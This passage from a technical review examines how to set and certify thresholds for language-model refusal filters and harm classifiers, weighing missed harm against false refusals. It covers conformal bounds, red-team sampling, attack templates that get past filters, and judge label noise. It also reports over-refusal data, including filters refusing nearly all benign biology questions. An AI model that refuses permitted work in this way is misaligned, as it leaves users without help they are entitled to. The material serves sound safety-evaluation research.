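| 10% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 12% | 0.1% |

The values in each column form a curve. Statisticians usually plot the share of harmful requests caught against the false-refusal rate and call the result a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold moves the filter along its curve, and only a better ranking of requests improves the curve itself. Using a sampling bound to set the threshold therefore selects a point on the model's existing curve.

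More training data can therefore help with only one of the two errors. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the limit on the controlled error holds for a training sample of any size, while the sample's size affects the quality of the scores and hence the other error. Making the scores more accurate as probabilities helps little. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) tests a gate that sends an input to a simple model when the input's score is good enough. Three standard corrections cut the average error of the gate's probabilities from 0.18 to 0.06, but they mostly preserve the ranking of inputs, so the share of inputs the gate could send to the simple model changed by at most 2.5 percentage points.

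### Limits that no threshold can meet

A pair of limits, such as 1% misses and 1% false refusals, is feasible only if some point on the curve satisfies both. With normal scores like those above, the averages would have to be at least 4.65 standard deviations apart to meet these 1% limits.

An operator can test feasibility with two calibration samples, one harmful and one harmless, splitting β equally between them:

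1. On the harmful sample, find the highest threshold that certifies the limit on misses.
2. On the harmless sample, find the lowest threshold that certifies the limit on false refusals.
3. If the second threshold is no higher than the first, every threshold from one to the other meets both limits. Raising t never adds false refusals, and lowering it never adds misses.

With 1,000 requests in each sample, a 1% limit on each error rate and joint confidence of 95%, the binomial sum allows r = 3 errors in each sample. Both limits can be met if the fourth-lowest harmful score is above the fourth-highest harmless score. The operator can then choose any threshold between those two scores, even after looking at the data, and the 95% confidence still holds.

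A failed test doesn't prove that the limits are incompatible, because the samples may be too small. To prove that, the operator needs the reverse test. If the 18th-lowest harmful score is no higher than the 18th-highest harmless score, then with at least 95% confidence no threshold meets both limits. Any threshold above that harmless score misses more than 1% of harmful requests, and any threshold at or below it refuses more than 1% of harmless ones. If neither test succeeds, the operator needs more samples.

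With a small sample, the error limits that can be certified are looser than the true tradeoff between the two error rates allows. In another simulation by Tong and colleagues, with 1,000 cases, the two classes' averages were one standard deviation apart. The true tradeoff allows one error rate to be 50% when the other is about 16%. A user who wanted the first rate below 50% could expect the 90%-confidence limit on the second to be above 20%.

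When the limits are incompatible, the operator can relax one, find a better scoring model or add a third response. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) adds a third response to a system that judges whether a particular person could get along a sidewalk. It calibrates separate thresholds for "passable" and "blocked", and the system answers "depends" when neither applies. A refusal filter could likewise allow requests that score below one threshold, refuse those at or above a higher one, and send the rest to a human or a more careful model. Both limits then hold for the filter's outright decisions. But if harmful and harmless scores are normally distributed with means 2 standard deviations apart, and both limits are 1%, about 62% of each kind of request would go to review.

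Another option is to set no threshold if none passes the required risk tests. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does this for alarms that predict a robot's failure. If any thresholds pass, its method chooses the one that catches the most failures early.

### How much any rule must withhold

A limit on harm can force a minimum number of refusals even with a perfect scoring model. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives this minimum for language models that extract names, fill in structured records or answer questions. The system releases outputs with high enough reliability scores and withholds the rest. Each output has a loss between 0 and 1. The *base risk* μ is the average loss over all outputs, and the target α limits the average loss among released outputs. When every loss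 is either 0 or 1, the average loss among released outputs is their impurity.

Suppose μ is greater than α, and let p be the share of outputs released.

1. Released outputs have an average loss of at most α, so they contribute at most αp to μ.
2. Withheld outputs have a loss of at most 1 each, so they contribute at most 1 − p.
3. Therefore μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which rearranges to

share withheld = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

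In one of Kotte's tests, a model with 72 billion parameters extracted names from news text with μ = 0.24. With α = 0.10, any valid rule must withhold at least 0.14/0.90 = 15.6% of outputs. For example, if 240 of 1,000 outputs are completely wrong and the rest are correct, withholding 156 of the wrong ones leaves 84 wrong among 844, or just under 10%. A 3-billion-parameter model had μ = 0.42 on the same task, so the minimum for it was 35.6%.

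A system can reach the minimum only if its score ranks completely wrong outputs last. Real systems have to withhold more, either because errors are spread thinly over many partly wrong outputs or because the score ranks outputs badly. A better score can help only with bad ranking. Kotte tested 716 configurations of models, datasets and scores, and the most successful of three statistical bounds certified 80 of them at strict targets.

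This minimum applies when α limits the risk among released outputs. If α limited the overall harm rate instead, the rule would have to withhold at least μ − α of outputs, or 14% in the first example. If α limited the miss rate, and outputs were either harmful or harmless, the minimum would be μ(1 − α), or 21.6%.

For ordinary chatbot traffic, the minimum is very small. If 0.1% of requests are harmful and the impurity target is 0.005%, an ideal filter must refuse 950 of 1,000,000 requests, all of them harmful. The filter in the running example refuses 10,940 for almost the same impurity. The 9,990 harmless requests it refuses are due entirely to its imperfect ranking, not to the safety target.

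### ConformalGuard: what a 1% limit costs

Bista and colleagues measured the downside of a one-sided guarantee in *ConformalGuard*, the email study mentioned earlier. They combined 39,935 emails from four public collections, with the legitimate ones coming from Enron and SpamAssassin. The "malicious" class was 71.3% spam and 28.7% phishing, so the results are mostly about spam. The test set had 3,911 legitimate and 4,080 malicious emails.

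The researchers trained BERT on 26,202 emails but only prompted Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for the probability of phishing. For each model, they tuned one threshold on validation emails and set another by conformal prediction from the 2,000 legitimate calibration emails. At a 1% target, the conformal rule flags an email only if at most 19 of those 2,000 scored as high or higher. *Recall* is the share of malicious emails flagged.

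| Scorer | Distinct scores | Tuned: false positives | Tuned: recall | Conformal: false positives | Conformal: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

All three conformal thresholds met the target. The share of malicious emails missed barely increased with BERT, but rose from 6.2% to 12.5% with Claude. With GPT-4o, nearly half of the malicious emails were missed.

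Much of GPT-4o's loss comes from its having only ten scores. A threshold can fall only between two neighboring scores, and the available thresholds jumped from 0.1% false positives to 1.5%, so the rule had to take the stricter one to meet the 1% target. Any target from 0.1% to 1% gave the same threshold and the same 56.4% recall.

Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because it preserves their order and keeps equal scores equal. The researchers tried temperature scaling, which stretches or compresses probabilities, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to them. For Claude and GPT-4o, both gave exactly the same results as the plain tuned threshold.

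Coarse scores alone can't explain Claude's 4.0% false-positive rate after tuning, because a threshold that flagged at most 1% of the legitimate validation emails should flag about 1% of similar test emails. A likely cause is that the code took the score at the 99th percentile and flagged every email at or above it, including a large group tied at that score. Counting the flagged validation emails would have revealed this. The comparison therefore probably makes careful tuning look worse than it is.

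#### Averaging scores and breaking ties

The researchers then ran GPT-4o with random variation in its answers and averaged three runs for each email. A single run gave 33 distinct scores and 28.5% recall. The average of three gave 105 distinct scores and 73.2% recall, with false positives at about 0.5% both times. The single run had more distinct scores than the original ten and still did worse, so a finer scale isn't enough. Averaging also removes noise from the ranking, but it triples the number of model calls, and the operator has to fix the averaging procedure before calibrating.

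Breaking ties at random raised the recall of the original scores to 80.0%, with 1.1% false positives on the test set. But 17.2% of decisions then depended on the random draw, and two draws gave different decisions on 7.0% of emails. Bista and colleagues prefer repeatable decisions and say they would reject GPT-4o as a scorer at this target.

#### Calibrating on one source and testing on another

A simple classifier could identify an email's source from its text with 97.7% accuracy, so a threshold calibrated on one source may not work on another.

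With BERT, a threshold calibrated on legitimate Enron email flagged 2.1% of legitimate SpamAssassin email, about twice the 1% target. GPT-4o flagged 1.7% of legitimate Enron email after calibration on SpamAssassin, but none of the 801 SpamAssassin emails after calibration on Enron. Claude met the target in both directions, at 0.6% and 0.8%. BERT exceeded the target despite having by far the best recall, so even a good scorer can flag too much legitimate email when the source changes.

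### Over-refusal in current models and filters

Researchers first measured over-refusal with safe prompts that look dangerous. XSTest has 250 such prompts, and the later OR-Bench has 80,000. More recent work compares refusals of risky and harmless requests in the same field, or measures over-refusal and missed harm together.

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design prompts in May 2026. Each set of three prompts described the same kind of task for an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a protein from a toxin or tightly regulated organism. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models, but a model's overall rate was a poor guide to how well it distinguished between the risk levels. Grok 4.20 distinguished best but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 distinguished much less well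 than its predecessors and was no better at detecting the riskiest prompts. Even those prompts describe plausible research, so refusing one isn't necessarily correct. Of the refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% had the same policy reason code, which the researchers take as a sign that a filter on the service produced them, rather than case-by-case reasoning by the model.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, mostly older ones, in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. On OR-Bench, the share of benign prompts refused ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% and had almost no correlation with the share of toxic prompts that got an unsafe answer (r = −0.03). Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of benign prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of toxic ones, while the rates for Airavata-7B were 40.70% and 11.70%. These results are consistent with the trade-off, which applies to different thresholds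 on one model's scores. Different models have different curves, and some are worse on both rates.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is the best-documented recent case of filters in a commercial product. Its filters are separate from the model's own refusals and were much stricter. Anthropic describes the model's own refusals as very rare for benign prompts about its general usage policy. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 switch to an older model on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, and another firm, Vals AI, reported refusal rates of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

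Anthropic later loosened these filters. The biology update came in August 2026. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic said that Fable 5.1's filters produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's.

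These announcements give relative changes, which are of little use to other operators. An 85% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 1.5% or from 1% to 0.15%. The figure also counts interventions, some of which may have been correct. To check a guarantee, an outsider would need the threshold or the rule that sets it, the false-refusal and miss rates, and the number and origin of the cases behind each rate. Research papers sometimes publish most of this, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* did with its target of 0.1% refusals on WildChat, but developers' public statements about their product filters seldom do.

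### Choosing a tolerance

Suppose a miss costs k times as much as a false refusal, and the risk score is an accurate probability of harm, q. Refusing a request avoids an expected cost of qk and adds an expected cost of 1 − q, so refusal is worthwhile when

q > 1/(k + 1)

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false refusal, the filter should refuse anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. The tolerances for misses and false refusals follow from this threshold.

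Most scores aren't accurate probabilities, but an operator can still calculate the price of moving between two measured thresholds. Lowering Jev's threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stopped another 4.2% of harmful prompts and refused another 9.2% of safe ones. If half of all traffic were harmful, this would be worthwhile whenever a miss cost more than 2.2 times as much as a false refusal. If 0.1% were harmful, a miss would have to cost about 2,200 times as much. (Those safe prompts came from XSTest, so the real price is probably lower.)

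The same calculation applies to the Claude email filter. If 2% of email is malicious, the conformal threshold avoids about 314 false alarms per 10,000 emails but misses about 13 more malicious ones. It is the better choice only if missing a malicious email is less than about 25 times as bad as a false alarm. The 1% target used to set the threshold does not reflect how bad each error is.

A sampling theorem can't determine k, because the calibration sample contains scores and labels but no information about how bad each kind of error is. The theorem gives a valid threshold whether ε is set to 0.1%, 1% or 30%. Tong and colleagues say that the user chooses both the error limit and the confidence level. The sample can show how many false refusals it takes to prevent a miss, but someone has to decide whether preventing the miss is worth those refusals, and the people refused are often not the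 people a miss would hurt.

A tolerance can also come from the amount of harm that someone is prepared to accept in a year. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, imagine a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year. That is one in about 315 million requests, or roughly 3 × 10⁻⁹, which they round to 10⁻⁹. This limits the rate of harm across all requests. If 0.1% of requests were attempts to get a forbidden response, the tolerable miss rate for those attempts would be about three in a million. Someone still has to judge that one forbidden response a year is acceptable. In their experiments, Emde and colleagues calculated limits for individual responses with the system set to reject 10% of legitimate responses.

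The harm from a false refusal depends on what happens next. When Fable 5's filter fires, the user usually gets an answer from a slightly weaker model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on their system card, argues that this makes a 5% rate tolerable, since the practical alternative is to use the weaker model all the time. But Weidener and colleagues note that a refusal at any step of an automated research pipeline ends the whole run. If each of 20 steps has an independent 1% chance of a false refusal, about 18% of runs fail.

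The harm from a miss changes too. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters what it called a "wider safety margin" because the model was more capable of cyberattacks. In the formula, k had gone up, so the threshold should come down. In Anthropic's programming tests, Claude Sonnet 5 showed a similar tradeoff within the model itself, refusing malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refusing more.

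### A helpfulness budget in practice

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) lets the operator set a budget for average safety loss. The system combines a "Primary" model, which scores possible answers for helpfulness, with a "Guardian" model, which selects for safety. If the Primary's highest-scoring answer leads all others by more than a margin λ, the system uses it. Otherwise, the Guardian chooses among the answers within λ of the highest score. A larger λ therefore sends more decisions to the Guardian. Conformal risk control sets λ to the smallest value that keeps the average safety loss within the budget.

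The test used 3,552 pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which people compared answers for helpfulness and safety. It included only pairs in which the more helpful answer was not the safer one. GPT-4.1 was the Primary, and the Guardian picked the answer with the lower severity label, on a scale from 0 to 3. The loss was the chosen answer's severity minus the safer answer's. Each of 30 trials used 500 pairs for calibration and 500 for testing.

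| Budget for average excess severity | Measured excess severity | More helpful answer chosen | Decisions by the Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 0.676 | 51.9% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 0.571 | 47.5% | 19.0% |
| 0.40 | 0.379 | 39.3% | 51.8% |
| 0.30 | 0.245 | 32.5% | 71.7% |
| 0.10 | 0.080 | 21.4% | 91.8% |
| Guardian alone | 0 | 15.6% | 100% |

The average loss stayed within every budget. The published rule adds 1/(n+1) to the average loss, although a loss that can reach 3 requires 3/(n+1). With 500 pairs, the difference is 0.004. The table shows how much helpfulness is lost each time the budget is tightened. For example, reducing the budget from 0.40 to 0.30 lowered by 6.8 percentage points the share of cases in which the system chose the more helpful answer.

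Routing by the calibrated margin picked the more helpful answer only 1.2 to 3.7 percentage points more often than choosing between Primary and Guardian at random with the same average severity. The Primary's confidence in its favorite answer is a weak indicator of whether that answer is safe, and calibration can't make up for that.

The safety labels are also imperfect. The Guardian always chose the less severe answer, but in 15.6% of pairs this was the more helpful answer, not the one the annotators had judged safer.

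The budget rests on a value judgment, because averaging severity treats one violation at level 3 as equal to three at level 1. An operator who considers a level-3 violation a hundred times worse than a level-1 violation would need a different loss, and the same budget of 0.30 would then permit a very different set of answers.

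## Whether calibration samples represent real requests

The bounds so far assume that calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable. But nobody can draw a random sample of next month's harmful requests, so operators calibrate on old logs, public benchmarks and prompts from red teams (people hired to attack the system). The assumption can therefore be false even before the traffic changes.

### Exchangeable or i.i.d.

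The average guarantee needs only exchangeability, because its proof relies only on the new case being equally likely to take any rank. Proofs of the high-confidence guarantee usually assume i.i.d. cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains that the sample's ranked scores must lie close to the corresponding population quantiles, which exchangeability alone doesn't ensure.

Suppose an operator draws 1,000 prompts without replacement from an archive of 1,100 harmful prompts and sets r = 4. With i.i.d. cases, the chance of a true miss rate above 1% was 2.9%. Here, the chance that the filter misses more than 1% of the remaining 100 prompts is 9.6%. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) derives the formula for finite batches used to calculate this probability.

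Marques F. also shows that the problem disappears if the exchangeable sequence could continue forever. The long-run error rate then follows the same Beta distribution as in the i.i.d. case. By de Finetti's theorem, such a sequence behaves as if someone had picked one distribution at random and then drawn every case from it independently. So for a filter with a lot of traffic, the difference between exchangeable and i.i.d. data matters little, and much less than whether the sample is exchangeable with the traffic.

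### Paraphrases and agent runs

Red teams and benchmark authors often reword one attack many times. *Intent Laundering* (2026) measured this repetition in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. At a fairly loose similarity threshold, only about 11% of the prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% in a same-sized set of school maths problems. If AdvBench contained only 57 independent prompts and a filter caught every one, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate would be 5.1%, compared with 0.57% for 520 independent prompts.

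The average guarantee also fails. For example, say there are four attack templates with five paraphrases each, and the filter gives all paraphrases of a template the same score. The four scores are 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85.

1. With n = 20 and a 10% target, α(n+1) = 2.1, so r = 1.
2. The threshold is the second-lowest of the 20 scores, which is 0.40.
3. The operator expects an average miss rate of at most 2/21, or 9.5%.
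4. A new attack uses a new template, whose score is equally likely to take any of five ranks among the templates. It falls below the lowest of the other four with probability 1/5, so the average miss rate is 20%.

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, repair the rule by giving every group the same total weight, however many cases it contains. They assume that the groups are exchangeable with one another and that the cases within each group are exchangeable too. For a refusal filter with K templates, the operator chooses the highest t that satisfies

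(s₁(t) + … + s_K(t) + 1) / (K + 1) ≤ α

where s_k(t) is the share of template k's paraphrases that the filter would miss. This is conformal risk control with a whole template as one case. With four templates the left-hand side is never below 1/5, so no threshold can meet a 10% target and the filter must refuse everything. The operator needs at least nine templates, and more paraphrases of the same four won't help.

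Paraphrases usually get different scores, and then they carry some extra information. How much depends on whether they tend to fall on the same side of the threshold, as Noonan (2026) shows in *The Exceedance Design Effect*. For groups of m cases, clustering multiplies the variance of the error rate, in large samples, by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between "below the threshold" for two cases in one group. With ten paraphrases per template and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 1,000 prompts are worth about 526. Real values can be far worse. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about industrial maintenance, has about 45 versions of each underlying question and a correlation near 0.9. That gives a factor of about 40 and leaves roughly 130 effective samples.

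The correlation can also change with the threshold. When Noonan drew about 1,000 sentences as whole documents, the effective sample size was 217 independent sentences at the median score and 621 at the 95th percentile. Noonan warns against using an effective sample size in a bound that assumes independent cases, because it describes only the variance. If the templates are independent, it is safer to keep one random paraphrase of each and apply the binomial sum to the templates.

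Actions from the same agent run form clusters as well, since they share a task, a set of instructions and any early mistake. Noonan studied a similar case, 25,028 partly finished answers to 500 questions. Drawing whole questions instead of separate answers made the error rate vary about 4.5 times as much between samples, so the data held about as much information as 1,300 independent answers. Similarly, Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial.

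Counting each template once also means that the bound limits the miss rate on a new template, while real attackers may mostly reuse a few popular ones that the filter handles well. In Noonan's data, switching from equal weight per row to equal weight per question moved the share below the cutoff from 89.1% to 84.1%. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, extend the grouped method to a new group with a few cases already observed, which could suit a newly discovered attack. But they assume that a group's size is unrelated to its contents, whereas attackers copy attacks that work, which makes those groups larger.

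### Cases that an earlier filter selected

Many labelled examples exist only because an older filter flagged them and a person then reviewed them. The harmful requests that the old filter missed never enter the sample. If they make up a share u of all harmful requests, and the new filter misses a share x of them, then

true miss rate ≤ (1 − u) × ε + u × x

Suppose the old filter caught 90% of harmful requests, and the operator certifies a 1% miss rate for the new scoring model on those requests. If the new model tends to miss the same requests as the old filter, its miss rate on the other 10% is close to 100%, and its overall miss rate could be 10.9%. If its errors are unrelated to the old filter's, its miss rate on the other 10% is about 1%, and the bound still holds. The operator can't tell from the calibration sample which case applies, because the sample contains none of the requests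 the old filter missed.

Selection affects harmless examples in the opposite direction. Bista and colleagues point out that the confirmed-legitimate emails a company keeps come from automatic clearance, analysts' reviews or customers' confirmations. Automatically cleared emails exclude every legitimate email that the old filter flagged, so a threshold calibrated on them will be too low and flag too many legitimate emails. They suggest matching the calibration set to the test set on known features, such as whether emails have full headers, but this can't correct for unmeasured differences.

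Noonan gives an example in which two populations produce identical distributions of retained scores, although the share below a given cutoff differs by 8.1 percentage points. More data of the same kind would not reveal the difference. If the operator also reviews a random 1% of the requests that the filter lets through, it can count each harmful one it finds 100 times. This weighting works only if every kind of request had some chance of being reviewed.

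### Red teams and the attacker pool

Red-team prompts look different from ordinary requests. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful prompts, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a standard measure of shared wording, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. As Kaur acknowledges, this doesn't show that the benchmark prompts differ from real attacks, which may look just as different from ordinary requests. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question.

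For Conf-Guard, Zhang and colleagues argue that attackers picked at random from one pool produce exchangeable conversations, however freely they adapt. This requires the next attacker to be picked at random from the same pool. Zhang and colleagues add that a developer can collect such a calibration sample in practice by hiring randomly chosen red teams.

The argument is correct, and it answers the common objection that adaptive attacks can't be exchangeable. But real attackers don't come from the developer's pool. They may have more time, speak other languages or know tricks that nobody in the pool knows. Kaur makes the general point that if harm occurs only on prompts that the test almost never samples but that make up almost all real use, a perfect test result puts no limit on harm in use.

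The choice of pool can make a very large difference. Human testers, for example, got past Conf-Guard far more often than GPT-4.1 did.

A developer could argue that the pool is a random sample from a wider population of attackers. Each attacker would then count as one case, however many conversations they contribute. With 20 attackers, the lowest average miss rate the developer could certify for a new attacker is 1/21, or 4.8%. To certify a 1% miss rate at 95% confidence, the developer would need 299 attackers. The population would still be limited to people who accept red-teaming jobs.

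False refusals are much easier to bound, because the operator can take a random sample of real traffic and doesn't need to label it. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, a threshold that refuses at most 1% of all traffic refuses at most about 1.001% of harmless requests. A bound on misses, by contrast, usually holds only for a particular set of attackers.

### When a model decides what is harmful

Labelling thousands of cases by hand is slow, so developers often use a language model to label them. The bound then applies to the model's labels. In the machine-written conversations that Zhang and colleagues used, the attacking model labelled its own prompts and the responding model labelled its own replies.

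A judge that overlooks some harm has the same effect as an old filter that let it through. In the formula above, u becomes the share of harmful requests that the judge calls harmless. The table shows the true miss rate when the certified rate is 1%:

| Judge overlooks | Filter misses 1% of those | Filter misses 20% | Filter misses 50% | Filter misses all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of harm | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 6.0% |
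| 10% of harm | 1.0% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 10.9% |
| 20% of harm | 1.0% | 4.8% | 10.8% | 20.8% |

The damage depends on the judge's error rate and on whether the judge misses the same requests as the filter. If the two are similar models, they will probably overlook the same subtle requests, and the true rate will be towards the right of the table.

*Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) argues that conformal prediction still covers the true labels unless someone designs the noise to defeat it. Two recent experiments fit this view. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped 15% of their calibration labels at random, the error rate against the true labels fell from 5.4% to below 0.1%, but the abstention rate rose from 25% to 77%. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for deciding when to trust an AI judge's choice between two answers, also stayed within its 10% error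 target with up to 20% of labels flipped, though at 20% many configurations accepted almost no cases.

Both experiments flipped labels at random, which makes some confident, correct outputs look wrong, so the calibration rule becomes stricter. But if the judge misses the same harmful requests as the filter, the lowest-scoring ones drop out of the sample and the threshold rises. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) proves that label noise can raise or lower the true coverage, depending on how the scores are distributed, so noise can do harm even when no attacker designed it.

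Some methods correct for the noise. If the judge's error rates are known, the method in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) can recover the threshold that clean labels would give. It handles unequal error rates but assumes that errors depend only on the true label, which is false for a judge that catches blatant requests and overlooks subtle ones. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) states a finite-sample guarantee for uniform noise, with an extra allowance that depends on the sample size, the noise level and the desired confidence. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers continuously updated thresholds, again for uniform noise at a known rate.

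Asking the judge about the same item several times adds less information than the same number of independent verdicts would, because the repeated verdicts are correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the clustering factor to these repeated verdicts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten verdicts are worth about 1.8 independent ones (10/5.5).

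People can check the judge's decisions, but checking the requests it cleared takes many labels. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, people must label 29,956 randomly chosen cleared requests and find none harmful to show with 95% confidence that the judge misses no more than about a tenth of the harmful requests. A red team's prompts require fewer labels because harm is common among them, but the result applies only to that red team.

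### Recalibrating after an update

A threshold's guarantee holds only for the scoring procedure that produced the calibration scores. Suppose an update replaces every score with its square. The ranking of requests stays the same, so the new scorer separates harmful requests from harmless ones as well as the old one did. But a harmful request that used to score 0.7 now scores 0.49, which is below a threshold of 0.5, so the system no longer refuses it. Recalibrating would move the threshold to 0.25 and restore the old behavior.

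Real updates change the ranking as well. A new model version, a reworded scoring prompt or a different number of averaged runs can each move scores across the threshold. Bista and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed order:

1. train and validate the scorer,
2. freeze it, including its prompt,
3. score a fresh calibration set, and
4. set the threshold and deploy.

After an update, the operator can keep the old calibration requests and their labels and score the requests again, provided nobody used them to train or choose the update. If the developers kept trying prompts until one did well on the calibration set, they need new requests.

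Conversations are harder to reuse. Updating the chatbot changes its replies, and the attackers would have responded differently to the new ones, which rescoring old transcripts doesn't reproduce. Conf-Guard's guarantee covers the chatbot and the filter together, so changing either one requires new conversations.

### What tests of exchangeability can detect

A common check is to pool the calibration and test cases, split them at random many times, and see whether the error rate matches the target. It nearly always will, because the random split itself makes the cases exchangeable. Noonan describes such a check for PASC, a method for calibrating a program that finds names in text. Coverage averaged 95.0% over 200 random splits, matching the 95% target, but was only 90.6% on the original test set.

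The operator should instead compare the original groups with a *permutation test*. This involves measuring some difference between the calibration scores and a fresh sample, then shuffling the cases between the two groups many times to see how often chance produces a difference at least as large. For PASC, with 1,000 calibration scores and 500 test scores, a gap as large as the one on the original test set would arise by chance about one time in a thousand. That is good evidence against exchangeability, but it doesn't show whether the cause is clustering, a different source or something else.

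A test can also detect differences that don't affect the error rate. Bista and colleagues' email sources were easy to tell apart by their text, but Claude's threshold carried over from one to the other. Only differences that move scores across the threshold change the error rate, so comparing scores is more useful than comparing texts.

Passing a test is weak evidence when harmful cases are scarce. Suppose the certified miss rate is 1% but the true rate is 3%. The operator labels 100 fresh harmful requests and raises an alarm if the filter misses four or more. If the true rate were 1%, this would happen less than 2% of the time. At 3%, it happens only 35% of the time, so the operator would usually fail to detect the higher rate.

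Holding out whole groups is a harder test than a random split. The operator calibrates on some templates, attackers or sources and tests on the rest, as Zhang and colleagues did with attack strategies. A failure shows that the threshold doesn't carry over even between known kinds of attack. The test can't measure how the threshold performs on kinds of attack missing from every group.

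## When the mix of requests changes

A calibration sample can match a service's traffic on the day the operator sets the threshold and stop matching it a month later. Users arrive from another country, a new feature brings in longer prompts, or a jailbreak spreads on social media. Such a difference between the calibration cases and the cases met in use is a *distribution shift*. (A filter can also cause a shift itself, when attackers respond to it, but that is a separate problem.)

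If harmful requests become more common without changing in kind, the miss rate and the false-refusal rate both stay the same. Error rates can rise when the examples within a class change. For instance, a change of email source doubled BERT's false positives, and unseen attack strategies broke the guarantee for some of the classifiers tested with Conf-Guard.

### Two corrections for a limited shift

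Let P be the distribution of the calibration cases and Q the distribution of the new ones. Let E be the event that the filter fails on a case. The operator has certified that P(E) ≤ ε and wants an upper bound on Q(E).

The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If it is at most η, then Q(E) can exceed P(E) by no more than η, so

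Q(E) ≤ ε + η

Alternatively, suppose that no case becomes more than Γ times as likely as before. Adding up the cases that make up E gives

Q(E) ≤ Γε

With ε = 1%, a shift of η = 5% raises the limit on the violation probability to 6%, and a shift of Γ = 3 raises it to 3%. Both shifts change only this limit, so a high-confidence guarantee keeps its confidence of 1−β.

The two corrections suit different shifts. If 5% of harmful requests start using a new trick that the filter always misses, the miss rate rises to 0.95 × 1% + 5% = 5.95%, just under the 6% that the first correction allows. The second correction gives no useful bound, because the trick had probability zero before and Γ is therefore infinite. But if a familiar kind of attack grows from 20% to 60% of harmful requests, Γ is 3 and η is 40%, so the second correction gives a bound of 3% and the first gives 41%.

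An operator can also work backwards from the miss rate that must hold after the shift. To stay within 1% when Γ = 3, the operator has to certify a rate of 0.33%, which takes 898 harmful requests instead of 299 when r = 0. When η = 5%, no sample is large enough, because the certified rate would have to be below zero.

The values of η and Γ have to come from outside the calibration data. The same 1,000 calibration requests could precede a month with no change or a month when a new jailbreak becomes common, so no calculation on those requests can distinguish the two. An operator might use records of past changes or knowledge of who has access to the service. Fresh labelled requests would be better, but an operator with enough of them to estimate the shift can usually recalibrate instead.

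### Scenario programs that guard against nearby distributions

Control engineers apply the same corrections to whole designs. They start from an *ambiguity set*, a set of distributions any of which might be the real one, and look for the design with the best worst-case performance across the set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should buy when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Many later ambiguity sets contain every distribution within a chosen distance of a reference distribution.

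Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, combine this idea with the scenario approach. The designer samples from the reference distribution as usual but replaces the tolerance ε with a smaller one. If Γ limits the shift, the smaller tolerance is ε/Γ. For a single refusal threshold with r discarded samples, this gives

P(new miss rate > ε) ≤ Σ C(n,i) (ε/Γ)ⁱ (1−ε/Γ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, r

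With 1,000 harmful requests, ε = 1% and β = 0.05, the operator could previously set r = 4. With Γ = 3, only r = 0 is possible, so the threshold drops from the fifth-lowest sampled score to the lowest. The lower threshold causes more false refusals, and the number depends on the scoring model. For the ten-variable design discussed earlier, with a 5% tolerance and β = 10⁻⁶, a shift of Γ = 4 raises the number of samples the explicit formula requires from 953 to 3,811.

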